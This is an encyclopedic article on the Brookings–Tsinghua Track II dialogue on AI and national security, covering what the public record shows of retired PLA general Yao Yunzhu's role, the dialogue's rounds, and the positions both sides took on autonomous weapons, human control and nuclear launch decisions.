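# Yao Yunzhu and the Brookings–Tsinghua Dialogue on AI and National Security

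## The dialogue and Yao Yunzhu's background

Yao Yunzhu is a retired major general of China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) and a scholar of American military strategy and nuclear weapons policy. She sits on the academic committee of the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), which Tsinghua University in Beijing founded in November 2018. Since October 2019, CISS and the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, have brought Chinese and American experts together for unofficial talks on the military uses of artificial intelligence. The same series has "national security" in its name at Brookings and "international security" at CISS. The two institutions had held fourteen numbered rounds by February 2026.

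### Track I and Track II

Track I talks are between governments. The participants are officials who speak on instructions, and what they agree to can commit their states. Track II talks bring together people without that authority, such as academics, former officials, retired officers and sometimes company staff. They cannot negotiate, but they can try out an idea without the other side taking it as policy.

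DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* describes how the results of such talks reach governments. The May 2024 meeting it covers was not one of the fourteen rounds, but the method is much the same. A former senior US official, speaking anonymously, said that people who have left government "debrief over a beer" with their old colleagues and hope that the Chinese participants do the same. The American team also met Pentagon officials before the trip and planned to meet them again afterwards.

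Such dialogues give governments detailed study that their own staff cannot easily supply. In *From Geneva* (2026), a Brookings podcast with two members of the American team, R. David Edelman pointed out that officials have no time for hundred-hour dialogues or fifty-page studies of every question. Governments can also disown whatever the experts come up with. Edelman's interviewer, Ryan Hass, a China specialist at Brookings who once handled such visits and summits in government, acknowledged that he had heard plenty of scepticism about Track II, both in government and since leaving it.

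In 2019 there were few other US–China talks on AI and national security. John Allen, then president of Brookings, described a "marked absence" of sustained government talks on the subject in *Together, The U.S. And China Can Reduce The Risks From AI* (Fu and Allen, 2020). Chris Meserole, who helped launch the dialogue from the Brookings side, explained the worry in *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025), a Brookings webinar with members of both teams. As in earlier arms races, each military sees the other investing, cannot tell what the systems are for or how well they work, and invests more in response. Meserole added that one reason to start with only two countries was that nuclear norms had begun between the two superpowers and spread from there.

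Official talks came later and have been irregular. Presidents Biden and Xi endorsed an AI dialogue in November 2023, and their officials met once, in Geneva in May 2024. Hass has called that meeting "shambolic" because the two delegations arrived with different ideas of the agenda. In *中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设* (2026), which argues for joint work on AI safety, CISS deputy director Xiao Qian noted that the governments then held no formal AI talks for two years. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to resume them. The first session took place that September as part of the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Days later, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) announced a further round for November and a channel for reporting AI incidents. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported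 that, after the leaders met in Shenzhen that November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI.

For most of its existence, the dialogue has had no regular official counterpart. This is both its justification and its main weakness. Experts can help governments prepare to act, but they cannot make them do so. Kyle Chan, a Brookings researcher, said in China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) that an official track matters to the Chinese side because it shows that the top leadership has approved the subject.

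The dialogue is unofficial in that no participant speaks for a government, but some work for one. Zhu Qichao, who led the Chinese team in 2021 and 2022, worked at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology. A researcher from the Pentagon's National Defense University moderated a session in 2024.

### Hosts, funders and leaders

The idea for the dialogue took shape at Tsinghua's annual World Peace Forum in July 2019. Xiao told the Brookings webinar that CISS had held a special session on AI governance there, and that people from Brookings afterwards asked Fu Ying about a US–China dialogue on AI and national security. Fu, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, chaired CISS. The first round took place that October.

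Fu led the Chinese side in the early years and Allen led the American side. Allen, a retired four-star Marine Corps general, had commanded the NATO-led force in Afghanistan. He and Fu opened meetings and gave the project its standing, while specialists ran the working sessions. Li Bin, a professor of international relations at Tsinghua, headed the Chinese team in 2020, and Zhu Qichao had taken over by October 2021. Hass was the American project lead.

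Allen still appeared as the US chair in April 2022. By the autumn of 2023, the most prominent American participant was Colin Kahl. He had been under secretary of defense for policy in the Biden administration and later headed the US delegation. On the Chinese side, Xiao moderated sessions and closed the eleventh round with Kahl. Da Wei, director of CISS, spoke alongside Kahl at the thirteenth.

Two private organizations paid for the meetings: the Berggruen Institute, a think tank that publishes the magazine Noema, and the Minderoo Foundation, Andrew Forrest's Australian charity. Noema's *The U.S. and China Can Stop AI Warfare Before It Starts* explained the sponsorship with the phrase "a partnership of rivals", meaning cooperation on one urgent matter while the wider conflict goes on. Forrest opened the 2025 webinar, where Kahl thanked only Minderoo. CISS also named only Minderoo as the supporter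 of the tenth round, so Minderoo's share of the funding has probably grown.

The two teams agreed at the outset to keep their discussions and findings confidential. Fu and Allen ended that confidentiality on 17 December 2020 by publishing a pair of essays in Noema, and the next day experts from both institutions presented first results at a forum at Tsinghua. Meserole thought the privacy was worthwhile because people spoke more freely when they did not expect to read about what they said, and that dinners and side conversations also helped.

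The confidentiality agreement never kept the dialogue completely secret, though. Huang (2020), in *The Second Session of “China-US AI Security Dialogue” Held in Munich*, a notice that CISS posted the day after the second round, listed the topics, some general points of agreement and the seven members of the Chinese team. The confidentiality agreement evidently kept private who had argued what. Although that agreement has ended, CISS's notices still attribute most opinions to "experts" or "both sides", so they are a good guide to what a round covered but a poor guide to any individual's views.

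### The fourteen rounds

The chronology below is based on CISS's notices about individual rounds and, for the ninth and twelfth, on statements from Brookings. A dash marks a subject or place missing from those sources.

| Round | Date | Place | Main subjects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 23 October 2019 | Beijing | First group discussions of AI in weapons |
| 2 | 14 February 2020 | Munich | Off-limits areas, proportionality and human supervision, training data, norms |
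| 3 | 26–27 October 2020 | Online | The same four subjects; crisis management |
| 4 | 20 April 2021 | Online | — |
| 5 | 30 October 2021 | Online | Key terms; five escalation scenarios |
| 6 | 7 April 2022 | Online | Autonomous weapons, confidence-building, testing |
| 7 | Between April 2022 and September 2023 | — | — |
| 8 | 29 September 2023 | Milan | Terminology; military scenarios |
| 9 | 18 February 2024 | Munich | First six terms for a glossary |
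| 10 | 16–17 June 2024 | Bali | 23 terms; crisis simulation; official AI talks |
| 11 | 7 October 2024 | Venice | Catastrophic risks of advanced AI; disinformation |
| 12 | Due in February 2025 | Munich | — |
| 13 | 15–16 November 2025 | Dubai | Risk tiers, loss of control, non-state actors, nuclear weapons |
| 14 | 11–12 February 2026 | Munich | Loss of control, risk tiers, misuse, nuclear and biological security |

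Later CISS notices give 31 October 2020 as the date of the third round, but CISS (2020) described it as already over in a notice dated 30 October, so 26–27 October must be right.

The first three rounds dealt with AI-enabled weapons, in which AI performs some function, such as recognising targets, whether or not a human decides to fire. Small groups worked on four questions between meetings and exchanged their findings. The first was whether some targets or regions should be off limits to such weapons. The second was how human oversight and the legal principle of proportionality should apply to them, so that a strike does not cause excessive harm or set off a wider conflict. The third was what data developers may use for training, and whether states should promise not to corrupt each other's training data. The fourth was what part the two countries should play in writing international norms.

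Each side also wrote memos for the other in advance. Meserole thought the memos on how AI systems fail were perhaps the most useful. A military that believes its rival doesn't understand the dangers has a reason to rush and skip safeguards, because it expects the rival to do the same. A memo in which the other team describes those failures weakens that reason, but only for the people who read it, and the argument still has to reach the officials who buy the weapons.

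From the fifth round on, the experts spent more time on hypothetical crises. CISS reported that in that round they discussed five short scenarios in which autonomous systems contribute to escalation. In the sixth round, according to CISS (2022), they used more scenarios to look for confidence-building measures, steps that make one side's conduct easier for the other to interpret. They then discussed how militaries should test AI before deploying it.

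Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution, who designed many of these exercises, described the method at the 2025 webinar. Schneider wrote the accidents so that either country could have caused them, which made it harder for participants to simply repeat their country's usual positions. Once the teams could meet in person again, Chinese and American players sat on the same side and tried to contain the crisis. The two teams also took turns proposing scenarios, and Schneider learned something from their choices about what each side feared most.

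The discussions then moved beyond the battlefield. In Milan, the scenarios included drone swarms and large language models (CISS, 2023). In Bali, participants went through 23 terms, heard speakers on AI companies in both countries, discussed what the new official talks should cover, and ran a crisis simulation (CISS, 2024). Four months later in Venice, the first session was about catastrophic risks from advanced AI and the second was about disinformation (CISS, 2024).

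The main item at the Dubai round was a framework for sorting AI risks into tiers, so that the most dangerous uses get the strictest handling. CISS (2025) also lists an exercise on threats from non-state actors and work on defining "loss of control", roughly a situation in which people can no longer steer or stop an AI system. Both subjects came up again in Munich in February 2026, along with biological security and methods of aligning AI systems with human intentions (CISS, 2026). Attendance had grown from just over 20 people at the fifth round to more than 40.

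This shift partly follows the technology. In 2019 people were talking about AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players of the board game Go, and by 2023 they were talking about language models that anyone could use. There is probably also a diplomatic reason. Xiao and Zhu, in *Opportunities in Dialogues Regarding AI*, judged that the two countries would find agreement easier on social questions than on military security. A terrorist group with an AI-designed pathogen threatens both countries, and the two teams can discuss it without talking about their own armies' weapons. The drawback is that the hardest military questions can get less attention. Nuclear weapons are the exception. They were on the programme in both Dubai and Munich, after Biden and Xi had agreed in Lima in November 2024 on human control over the decision to use them.

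### Yao's career

According to *Yunzhu Yao*, a profile by the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network, which works on nuclear risks in the region, Yao joined the PLA in 1970. She served as a soldier, staff officer and instructor before moving into research, where she directed first a research office and then a research centre. She earned a master's degree at the PLA's Foreign Languages Institute and a doctorate in military science at the Academy of Military Sciences.

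Yao also spent more time abroad than most officers of her generation could expect. She was a visiting scholar at the School of Oriental and African Studies in London in 1995–96, an Eisenhower Fellow in 1999 and a visiting fellow at Harvard in 2009–10. Her publications include *Post-war American Deterrence: Theories and Policies* and work on nuclear policy, arms control, Taiwan, the South and East China Seas and Korea. Her seat on the CISS academic committee connects her to the institution that hosts the Chinese side, but does not by itself show that she attended any round of the dialogue.

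Someone with this background would most obviously bring to such talks a knowledge of deterrence, which means preventing an attack by convincing an opponent that it would lose more than it gained. Deterrence depends on each side reading the other's actions correctly, and AI makes this harder. In an essay in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), Xiao warns that governments may increasingly mistake a system failure for hostile intent. The dialogue's scenarios center on this mistake, and someone who has studied how American strategists think about signals and retaliation could explain how Washington might respond to it.

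Yao's language training is also relevant to the dialogue, and she has translated books as well as written them. Shanahan, the retired Air Force general who was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, told DefenseScoop that in the Thailand series the two sides talked past each other about autonomous weapons until they wrote down their definitions. An American would say "system" where the Chinese word was translated as "platform". Nuclear diplomacy was also the model for the dialogue's glossary work. Xiao said that the five recognised nuclear powers published a glossary of nuclear terms in 2022 after ten years of difficult discussion, and that this encouraged the teams to try one for AI.

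How far arms control experience applies to AI is disputed. At the Brookings discussion covered by China Daily, James Andrew Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis, who has negotiated with China, said arms control is the wrong framework for now because the United States and China see the risks differently and lack the data that such negotiations need. He thought standards and general principles were more realistic. That approach would leave less work for treaty specialists but still plenty for specialists in crises.

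Retirement is an advantage in this setting because retired officers know how a command works but no longer speak for it. In the report by Xiao and colleagues, Sun Chenghao, a CISS fellow, includes them among the people who can keep discussing risk assessment and crisis decisions through Track II. Yao's profile mentions no training in computer science or engineering, but the Chinese team's list for the second round included the head of a human–computer interaction laboratory and two engineers from a state electronics company.

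## What the public record shows of Yao's part

Yao's seat on the CISS academic committee does not show whether she attended any of the rounds, helped write anything that came out of them, or changed what the Chinese team argued. Even regular attendance would not show that she influenced the team's positions.

A profile or staff list is enough to show that someone belongs to CISS. Showing that Yao attended a round would take a participant list, a captioned photograph or an account from someone who was there. Authorship requires her name on a publication or an acknowledgement from the people who wrote it. Influence is much harder to establish, because a team can get the same idea from many places. It would take something like successive drafts, or a team member's account of Yao arguing for a position that the others then adopted.

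The affiliation is well supported but hard to date. APLN's undated profile lists the committee seat as Yao's only current post. A later biography, *YAO Yunzhu* (2025), by the Institute of International and Strategic Studies at Peking University, does not mention CISS. It describes her as the emeritus head of a centre on US–China military relations at the Academy of Military Sciences, and as senior consultant to the secretariat of the Beijing Xiangshan Forum, a security conference. Short biographies leave things out, so the omission is not a sign that she has left the committee. But without a starting date, the seat is weak evidence of what she was doing in 2019.

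### Attendance

CISS's English notices on nine of the fourteen rounds do not mention Yao. The table lists every Chinese participant CISS named. The attendance figures include both teams.

| Round | Attendance | Chinese participants named |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | — | Fu Ying and a research team of seven |
| 3 | — | Fu Ying, Li Bin |
| 5 | More than 20 | Fu Ying, Zhu Qichao |
| 6 | More than 30 | Fu Ying, Zhu Qichao, Liu Chong |
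| 8 | More than 30 | Xiao Qian, Zhu Qichao |
| 10 | More than 30 | Chen Qi, Dong Ting, Li Qiang, Liu Chong, Lu Chuanying, Sun Chenghao, Xiao Qian |
| 11 | More than 30 | Xiao Qian |
| 13 | More than 30 | Da Wei |
| 14 | More than 40 | None |

For rounds 1, 4, 7, 9 and 12 there are only mentions in other CISS documents, without attendance lists.

Yao's absence from these notices is only weak evidence that she didn't attend, because they leave out most participants. CISS named only four of the more than 30 people from both countries in Venice. The people it names are nearly always chairs, moderators and speakers. Even its fullest notice, on the Bali round, named only people with a role in the programme. So Yao probably had no such role at the rounds where CISS listed the people who did, but she could have been in the room. Photographs don't help much either, since CISS captioned one from the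 sixth round just "Panelists". A Chinese-language notice or caption with the name 姚云竹 could still show that she attended a meeting.

The second round is the exception, since Huang Xiaojia listed all seven members of the Chinese research team and Yao was not among them. Fu Ying, who led the Chinese side that day, is not on the list either, so it covers the researchers but not necessarily everyone who came with them. Three of the seven (Li Bin, Hao Yinghao and Li Chijiang) publicly presented or discussed the first results that December, according to CISS (2020). This suggests that the core of the team stayed much the same through the first three rounds.

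In April 2024, CISS published a progress report, *The China-U.S. Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security*, which names 17 members of its team. Only three of the seven from Munich are among them. Yao is not named, but the list ends with "a few important team members who prefer not to be identified".

Zhu Qichao is missing from the 17 names, although he was certainly involved. He had led the Chinese team and helped close the Milan round only six months earlier. Xie Haibin, a professor of intelligent science who had spoken at one of the team's seminars in 2021, is also missing. Both men worked at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology, and CISS named both in another document later in 2024. The two officers CISS did name in April, Xu Weidi and Zhang Ling, had retired.

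If the anonymous members were mainly people still employed by the military, Yao is less likely to have been one of them, because she had retired too. But the inference rests on only four people. Yao also outranked Xu and Zhang, who had been senior colonels, and may have had her own reasons for discretion.

The evidence leaves three possible explanations for the missing name: Yao never belonged to the team, she belonged only in the early years, or she attended without CISS naming her. The list from Munich and the continuity of the working groups are evidence against membership in the first year, but they do not rule it out. She could have been a member between 2021 and 2023, or have attended almost any round unnamed. The two lists do show that CISS did not publicly count her as a member of the research team in February 2020 or April 2024.

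Evidence that Yao had joined another CISS meeting with Americans would not show that she took part in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, because CISS runs several such series. In April 2025, for example, it held talks with the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace that also dealt with AI, as CISS (2025) reported. A biography that credited Yao with "US–China talks on AI" would still have to give the date and the American host to identify which talks it meant.

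### Authorship

The evidence on who wrote the dialogue's publications is firmer. The Chinese glossary, CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024), ends by listing the 14 members of the working group that compiled it, and Yao is not among them. Seven worked at CISS: Xiao Qian, Chen Qi, Dong Ting, Sun Chenghao, Zheng Lefeng, Zhang Ding and Liu Yuan. Li Qiang, Lu Chuanying and Qi Haotian came from law and international relations at other universities. The remaining four had military backgrounds. Zhu and Xie were at the National University of Defense Technology, and Xu and Zhang had both worked at the PLA's National Defense University before retiring.

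CISS included Xu and Zhang, both retired officers, in the group and named them, so it had no obvious reason to leave Yao out if she was a full member. She might have commented on drafts without joining. The two teams set up a joint terminology group at the seventh round. According to CISS, it first met online on 10 August 2023, and it met again on 19 September (CISS 2023). CISS named no participants at either meeting.

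The essays that Fu Ying and John Allen published in December 2020 are much less informative about Yao's part. Fu and Allen credited the Chinese contributions to "Chinese experts" or "the Chinese side" and named no one from the research team, not even Li Bin, who led it. The omission is therefore not evidence about Li's role or Yao's.

Xiao Qian, Sun Chenghao, Lu Chuanying, Qi Haotian and Dong Ting each wrote an essay under their own name for the project's 2026 report on AI in the two countries. By then each side had published three reports on AI terms. The glossary work had moved on to AI risks by the twelfth round, in Munich on 13–14 February 2025, according to CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). The 2024 list of 14 applies only to the first Chinese report, so it doesn't identify who worked on the later ones.

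### Yao's argument about AI and war

The best evidence of Yao's own views on military AI is a short quotation from the Xiangshan Forum in October 2019, the month the dialogue began. Kristin Huang covered the forum for the South China Morning Post in *Xiangshan Forum in Beijing asks whether military AI will make war more acceptable*. Yao said that AI has many uses in war, such as making weapons more precise or speeding up decisions. She then said that replacing people with machines in combat might make war more acceptable because it can prevent casualties, but that "in the same way it also makes war easier".

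Written out in full, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Robots or other machines can take over some of the fighting from people.
2. A country that fights with machines loses fewer of its own people.
3. The prospect of such losses is part of what makes war unacceptable to leaders and the public.
4. Machines therefore weaken one of the restraints on going to war.

Yao said most of this outright, but she didn't say whose casualties machines would prevent. The argument works best if they are the casualties of the country deciding whether to fight, since its government has to answer for its own dead. Kristin Huang also paraphrased Yao as saying that AI was making conflicts more likely. That is a stronger claim than saying war becomes easier, because it requires that the other restraints, such as the expense of a war or the fear of retaliation, don't grow enough to make up for the one that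 has weakened.

Yao was not dismissing the lives saved, but total deaths equal the number of wars multiplied by the average number of deaths in each. If machines halved the average but the number of wars tripled, total deaths would rise by half, whereas if the number of wars rose by only a quarter, total deaths would fall. Yao gave no figures, and the argument shows only that fewer deaths per war need not mean fewer deaths overall.

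The most serious objection is that the same machines also make starting a war more dangerous. Jia Zifang and Wang Dong (2020), in *人工智能技术对战争形态的影响及其战略意义*, an article on how AI changes warfare, argued that AI strengthens the conventional deterrence of major powers. They wrote that it makes individual units more capable and unmanned ones cheaper, and lets them fight in decentralised networks that are more flexible and harder to destroy. It also speeds up the Boyd cycle, the loop in which a force observes, interprets, decides and acts. A government considering an attack would face an opponent with these same advantages. Jia and Wang also held that AI leaves nuclear deterrence intact, and concluded that overall it helps preserve a fragile balance between the major powers.

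This is a good reply when two well-armed countries face each other. A government that attacked a nuclear power with robots would still risk retaliation against its own people, so Premise 2 would fail. The reply is much weaker when only one side has the machines. A strong country could then attack a weak one at little risk to its own soldiers, and the weak country would have no improved deterrent. Another speaker at the same forum warned that AI was widening the technological gap between powerful countries and the rest, which would make such unequal conflicts more common.

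Chinese scholars also disagreed about whether nuclear deterrence would stay intact. Huang Zhong (2020), in *智能武器*, an article on intelligent weapons, expected countries with a lead in AI to become more willing to use or threaten strategic nuclear weapons, and countries facing defeat in an AI-enabled war to be tempted to use tactical ones. Huang Zhong predicted a new arms race and a sharply higher risk of war. If that is right, even major powers cannot rely on deterrence to offset the weaker restraint that Yao described. Neither side could cite a war between two AI-equipped powers, so in 2020 the disagreement rested on how each author expected governments to reason.

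In the words quoted from the forum, Yao mentioned faster decisions as a use of AI and did not call speed a danger. She warned about governments choosing war more readily. Speed is a familiar worry in this field, because a crisis may escalate before anyone has time to stop it. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, listed the speed of AI-enabled warfare among the feared risks, along with accidents and machine miscalculation. A war that nobody chose, caused by machines moving too fast, is a different problem from the one Yao raised and calls for different remedies.

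Yao's 2019 remarks at the forum came before the dialogue had produced any results and before large language models became a military concern. They contain nothing about AI in nuclear command or the value of talks with the United States, so they don't show her views on either. She may well have said more since, as she was still advising the forum's secretariat in November 2025.

### Influence on the Chinese team

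There is no known account of Yao arguing for a position that the Chinese team then took up. The dialogue's two 2020 essays also show little sign of influence from what she said in 2019. Her main argument, that sparing soldiers makes war easier, is in neither essay. Allen did include the speed of AI systems, and the rapid escalation it could cause, among the concerns the teams shared. This overlaps slightly with Yao's remark about faster decisions, but plenty of other people were saying the same thing. At Xiangshan itself, Lora Saalman of the EastWest Institute warned that an AI race could destabilise the global order.

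Yao could have had some influence without attending a round with the Americans, because the Chinese team prepared at its own seminars. At one in September 2021, Zhu Qichao gave the members their tasks, which included interpreting key terms from open documents and proposing ways to build trust (CISS 2021). CISS's list of the institutions that sent experts does not include the Academy of Military Sciences, where Yao had spent much of her career, though CISS might have counted her under Tsinghua. The team had held six of these seminars by September 2023.

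Individual influence is hard to trace even for the people CISS did name. The 14 members put their names to the glossary as a group, and they took many entries from existing documents, including national technical standards, military dictionaries and a paper that China submitted to the United Nations in 2022. Xu Weidi and Zhang Ling were members, but it is unclear which entries either of them worked on.

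## Chinese positions on weapons, human control and nuclear launch

The Chinese team's positions first became public in December 2020, in the two essays by Fu Ying and John Allen. Fu described what the Chinese experts had argued, mixed with her own opinions. Allen listed the questions the teams had worked on and what they had agreed. Each position below is attributed to the person who expressed it, and no evidence links any of these positions to Yao.

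### Why Fu Ying set aside a ban

Some experts want a worldwide ban on weapons that can identify and kill people autonomously. Fu thought a ban was unachievable because states would struggle to agree, negotiations would take a long time, and AI was developing so fast that its militarization was "all but inevitable". She preferred to apply existing international law to AI-enabled weapons and have countries cooperate on preventing the worst risks.

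This argument is about what states will accept, and it doesn't show that such weapons are acceptable. Its advantage is that existing law already binds armies without a new treaty, but the machines may not be able to meet that law's requirements. An attacker must tell soldiers from civilians and must not cause civilian harm that is excessive relative to the military gain. Fu herself was unsure that AI could reliably do either. If it can't, using a weapon that picks its own targets is already unlawful wherever civilians are nearby. Strict enforcement would then come close to the ban she had set aside, while loose enforcement would leave each army to judge its own weapons. Fu did not say who should decide whether a weapon meets the law's requirements.

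### The four questions of the first three rounds

Allen reported the questions about off-limits targets and "AI-free zones" but no answers. Fu wrote that the teams had discussed where to draw the boundaries, but she named no target or region. She did call for a ban on decision-aid software that is "not cognizant of responsibility or risk". Taken literally, that would ban all military decision aids, so she probably meant systems whose designers had ignored responsibility and risk.

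Allen listed three points that both teams affirmed, none of which names off-limits targets. The closest to this is that AI-enabled weapons should obey existing law, particularly the principles of distinction and proportionality, but that law already protects civilians from every kind of weapon. A list of off-limits targets would matter for things that are lawful to attack but reckless to let a machine attack, such as a satellite that watches for missile launches. Neither author discussed such cases.

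For Fu, proportionality meant that a state defending itself must keep its force in line with the seriousness of the attack, and that individual strikes must not do excessive damage to civilians. She wrote that AI-enabled weapons can hardly tell which attacks are necessary or proportionate, so commanders must keep the initiative and countries need to set a threshold for human involvement. Allen discussed proportionality and human oversight in terms of avoiding unintended escalation. Both teams affirmed that the weapons should operate under "appropriate human oversight or control", and that developers and operators should both be responsible for keeping them within the law.

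The word "appropriate" leaves most of the question open. According to Qi Haotian's summary in the 2026 report by Xiao and colleagues, the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons uses the same word, requiring that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". Neither wording sets the threshold that Fu asked for. The teams also justified oversight mainly by the technical limitations of AI, which will shrink. Fu's argument that machines do not share human responsibility and values should last longer, because better target recognition would not change who answers for an unlawful killing.

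Fu feared that a rival might contaminate a training set, causing a reconnaissance system to produce false reports and leaders to move forces in response. She wanted a minimum quantity of data and rules on how armies collect, label and monitor it. Allen gave the example of corrupted data causing a model to mistake civilian targets for military ones, but neither reported an agreement to refrain from such attacks. The teams both worried that machine learning fails in ways people don't expect, and they wanted more testing and more research into AI whose reasoning people can follow. A careful army will clean its own data without a treaty, but a promise not to poison a rival's data would mean little unless someone could detect a breach, which is difficult because skilfully poisoned data looks like ordinary error.

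On international norms, Fu reported that the Chinese experts especially wanted countries to accept legal responsibility for military AI and to take the initiative in making rules. She called for official US–China talks and an exchange of translated documents, and cited recent Chinese proposals, including Xi's call for a G20 meeting on AI. Allen compared the timing of the debate with that of cybersecurity, which governments began debating in earnest only after people had built and exploited global networks. In 2020, by contrast, most AI-enabled weapons were immature and few were in use. Allen argued that armies would be reluctant to give up such weapons once they had paid for them and included them in their plans.

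That opportunity has since narrowed. Qi wrote in 2026 that both countries had widely integrated AI into their weapons and support systems at the tactical level. On norms, the two teams affirmed in 2020 only that they should keep talking.

### Grading autonomy in five levels

The most concrete Chinese proposal in Fu's essay was a five-level scale of weapon autonomy: semi-automated, partially automated, conditionally automated, highly automated and fully automated. The scale was meant to clarify the human role at each level, but Fu offered it as an example and did not define the levels. Four of the names also appear in the scale engineers use for self-driving cars. On that scale, a conditionally automated car drives itself but may need a human to take over, while a highly automated car needs no human as long as it stays within set conditions.

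Suppose the levels mean roughly the same for weapons, and consider a drone that circles over an area and then dives onto a target. Its level could change during a single flight:

| Stage | What happens | Likely level |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outbound | The drone follows a route while an operator watches the video and looks for a target | Partially automated |
| Search | The software finds targets and asks the operator before attacking | Conditionally automated |
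| After jamming cuts the radio link | The software attacks anything in the area that matches a stored radar signature | Highly automated |

Fu wrote of grading "functional capabilities", which suggests grading the drone by the highest level it can reach. That is cautious, but a backup mode is only software and many weapons could have one, so too many would soon be graded at the top level. Grading by normal use would put the drone a level lower and miss the stage that matters most. Grading each stage would be accurate, but it would describe a mission rather than a weapon.

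The example also shows that an enemy can raise the level. Jamming caused the drone to choose its own target, without any commander deciding that it should. A rule about changes of level would therefore be more useful than a label on the weapon. It could require a drone that loses contact to return or crash harmlessly unless a commander had authorised it before launch to continue within a defined area and time. The five levels would still provide a vocabulary for writing such rules.

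### The 2024 interim reports

Both institutions published short accounts of the dialogue's progress in the spring of 2024, after nine rounds. CISS reported that the experts agreed on three dangers: AI that learns and changes too fast for people to predict, biased algorithms, and misuse by hackers or terrorists. They had also agreed to form a group that would use military scenarios to develop rules for AI weapons and emergency procedures. CISS's only comment on disagreements was that the two countries govern AI differently.

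The American account, Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, repeats the 2020 points on law and human oversight and adds a shared understanding that humans must control the final decision to use nuclear weapons. CISS did not mention nuclear weapons, perhaps for lack of space, but a Chinese institute may also prefer not to be the first to publish on its country's nuclear policy.

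Members of the two teams described other differences at the Brookings webinar in January 2025. Jacquelyn Schneider said that the United States had published policies on military AI, but the Americans were still waiting for similar public statements from China. Ryan Hass had the impression that the Chinese experts were more sceptical about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds human thinking in every area. Lu Chuanying doubted that current methods would lead there, though Xiao Qian said that experts in China were fiercely divided. Schneider thought it was more important to ask when leaders would believe that AI was good enough to trust with large strategic decisions.

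### Sisson's ranking and the Chinese replies

*Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* (2025), by Melanie Sisson, a member of the American team, proposes that two governments seeking to limit military AI first agree on a method for ranking its dangers. Sisson divides an AI-powered military crisis into four phases. It begins with a technical failure or a government's decision to use AI provocatively. The system then acts, the action does harm, and the harmed country responds, perhaps with AI-enabled weapons that can also fail.

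Sisson offers three ways to rank what could start such a crisis:

- **Risk**: multiply the probability of an event by the seriousness of its effects. Nobody has an accepted way to estimate the probabilities.
- **Volume**: count the foreseeable scenarios in which each kind of system leads to a crisis. Some scenarios are impossible to foresee.
- **Time**: start with the systems closest to military use. This relies on forecasts that need constant updating.

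Governments could also weigh any of these by the harm to civilians. The choice of method can change which danger comes first. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are ten ways for AI-guided drone swarms to cause a crisis and two for AI in missile warning, that only the swarms are in service, and that a failure in missile warning could be ten thousand times as deadly. Ranking by volume or time would put the swarms first. Ranking by risk would put missile warning first, unless its failure is more than ten thousand times less likely, and nobody knows whether it is. Sisson saw no basis for trusting one method over the others, but argued that this did not excuse inaction.

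In a reply mostly about politics, Xiao Qian described US–China competition in AI as a security dilemma, in which each country's efforts to protect itself make the other less secure, and called rebuilding basic trust "the only viable path forward". Xiao valued the ranking exercise as a rigorous, technical starting point for conversation but did not choose between the methods.

Sun Chenghao, the other Chinese respondent, did choose, preferring to start with mature systems while watching for newer ones that might suddenly come into use. Sun also wanted the degree of human control to depend on what a system is for. In nuclear command and in identifying targets for lethal force, Sun thought a person should either approve each action or supervise and be able to step in. Some surveillance and logistics systems could eventually run without either. This approach avoids giving a whole weapon one grade,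 but it is less strict than it sounds, since a supervised weapon may fire unless someone stops it in time. Sun also recognised that in many systems the human's approval is a formality.

In the two Chinese replies, Sun and Xiao both call for "red lines" but mean different things. Sun means military uses of AI that the major powers would agree to forbid, much like the off-limits areas of 2020. Xiao wants to mark off sensitive subjects on which the two countries cannot cooperate, so that they can work together on the rest.

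In reply, Colin Kahl raised the problem of verification. From the outside, it is extremely hard to tell a drone that uses AI from one that doesn't, and inspections thorough enough to find out could expose military secrets. The same problem would affect any agreement based on the five autonomy levels. Kahl therefore suggested steps that depend less on inspection, such as advance notice of exercises with drone swarms. He also proposed a pledge that no weapon would fire without human authorisation in peacetime encounters between the two militaries.

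Xiao's insistence on trust is open to question. R. David Edelman told the Brookings podcast in 2026 that the dialogue was based on mutual interest rather than trust. Xiao seems to have moved closer to this view. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), Xiao asked only for a minimum of mutual confidence and for both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a meeting.

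### Nuclear launch

In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. According to Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war*, five years of discussions in the dialogue laid the groundwork for this. Kahl was more careful at the webinar two months after Lima, saying that the teams had agreed on keeping humans in control of launch decisions and that the presidents had then endorsed the principle.

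The dialogue could have influenced the leaders' statement, since Brookings recorded the experts' understanding about six months earlier, shortly before the official talks of May 2024. But the US government did not need the dialogue to give it the idea, because its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review had already committed it to keeping a human in the loop. Beijing's decision to agree when it did still needs explaining.

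Good evidence of influence would be a Chinese official's account of using the team's work, a CISS memo whose wording reappears in the leaders' statement, or a change in Beijing's negotiating position after a briefing. Former officials such as Kahl had contacts mainly in Washington, where officials needed the least persuading. Qi wrote that Track II dialogues in general have had "tangible policy impact", but gave no example. The dialogue plausibly helped, but the public evidence doesn't support the claim that it "laid the groundwork".

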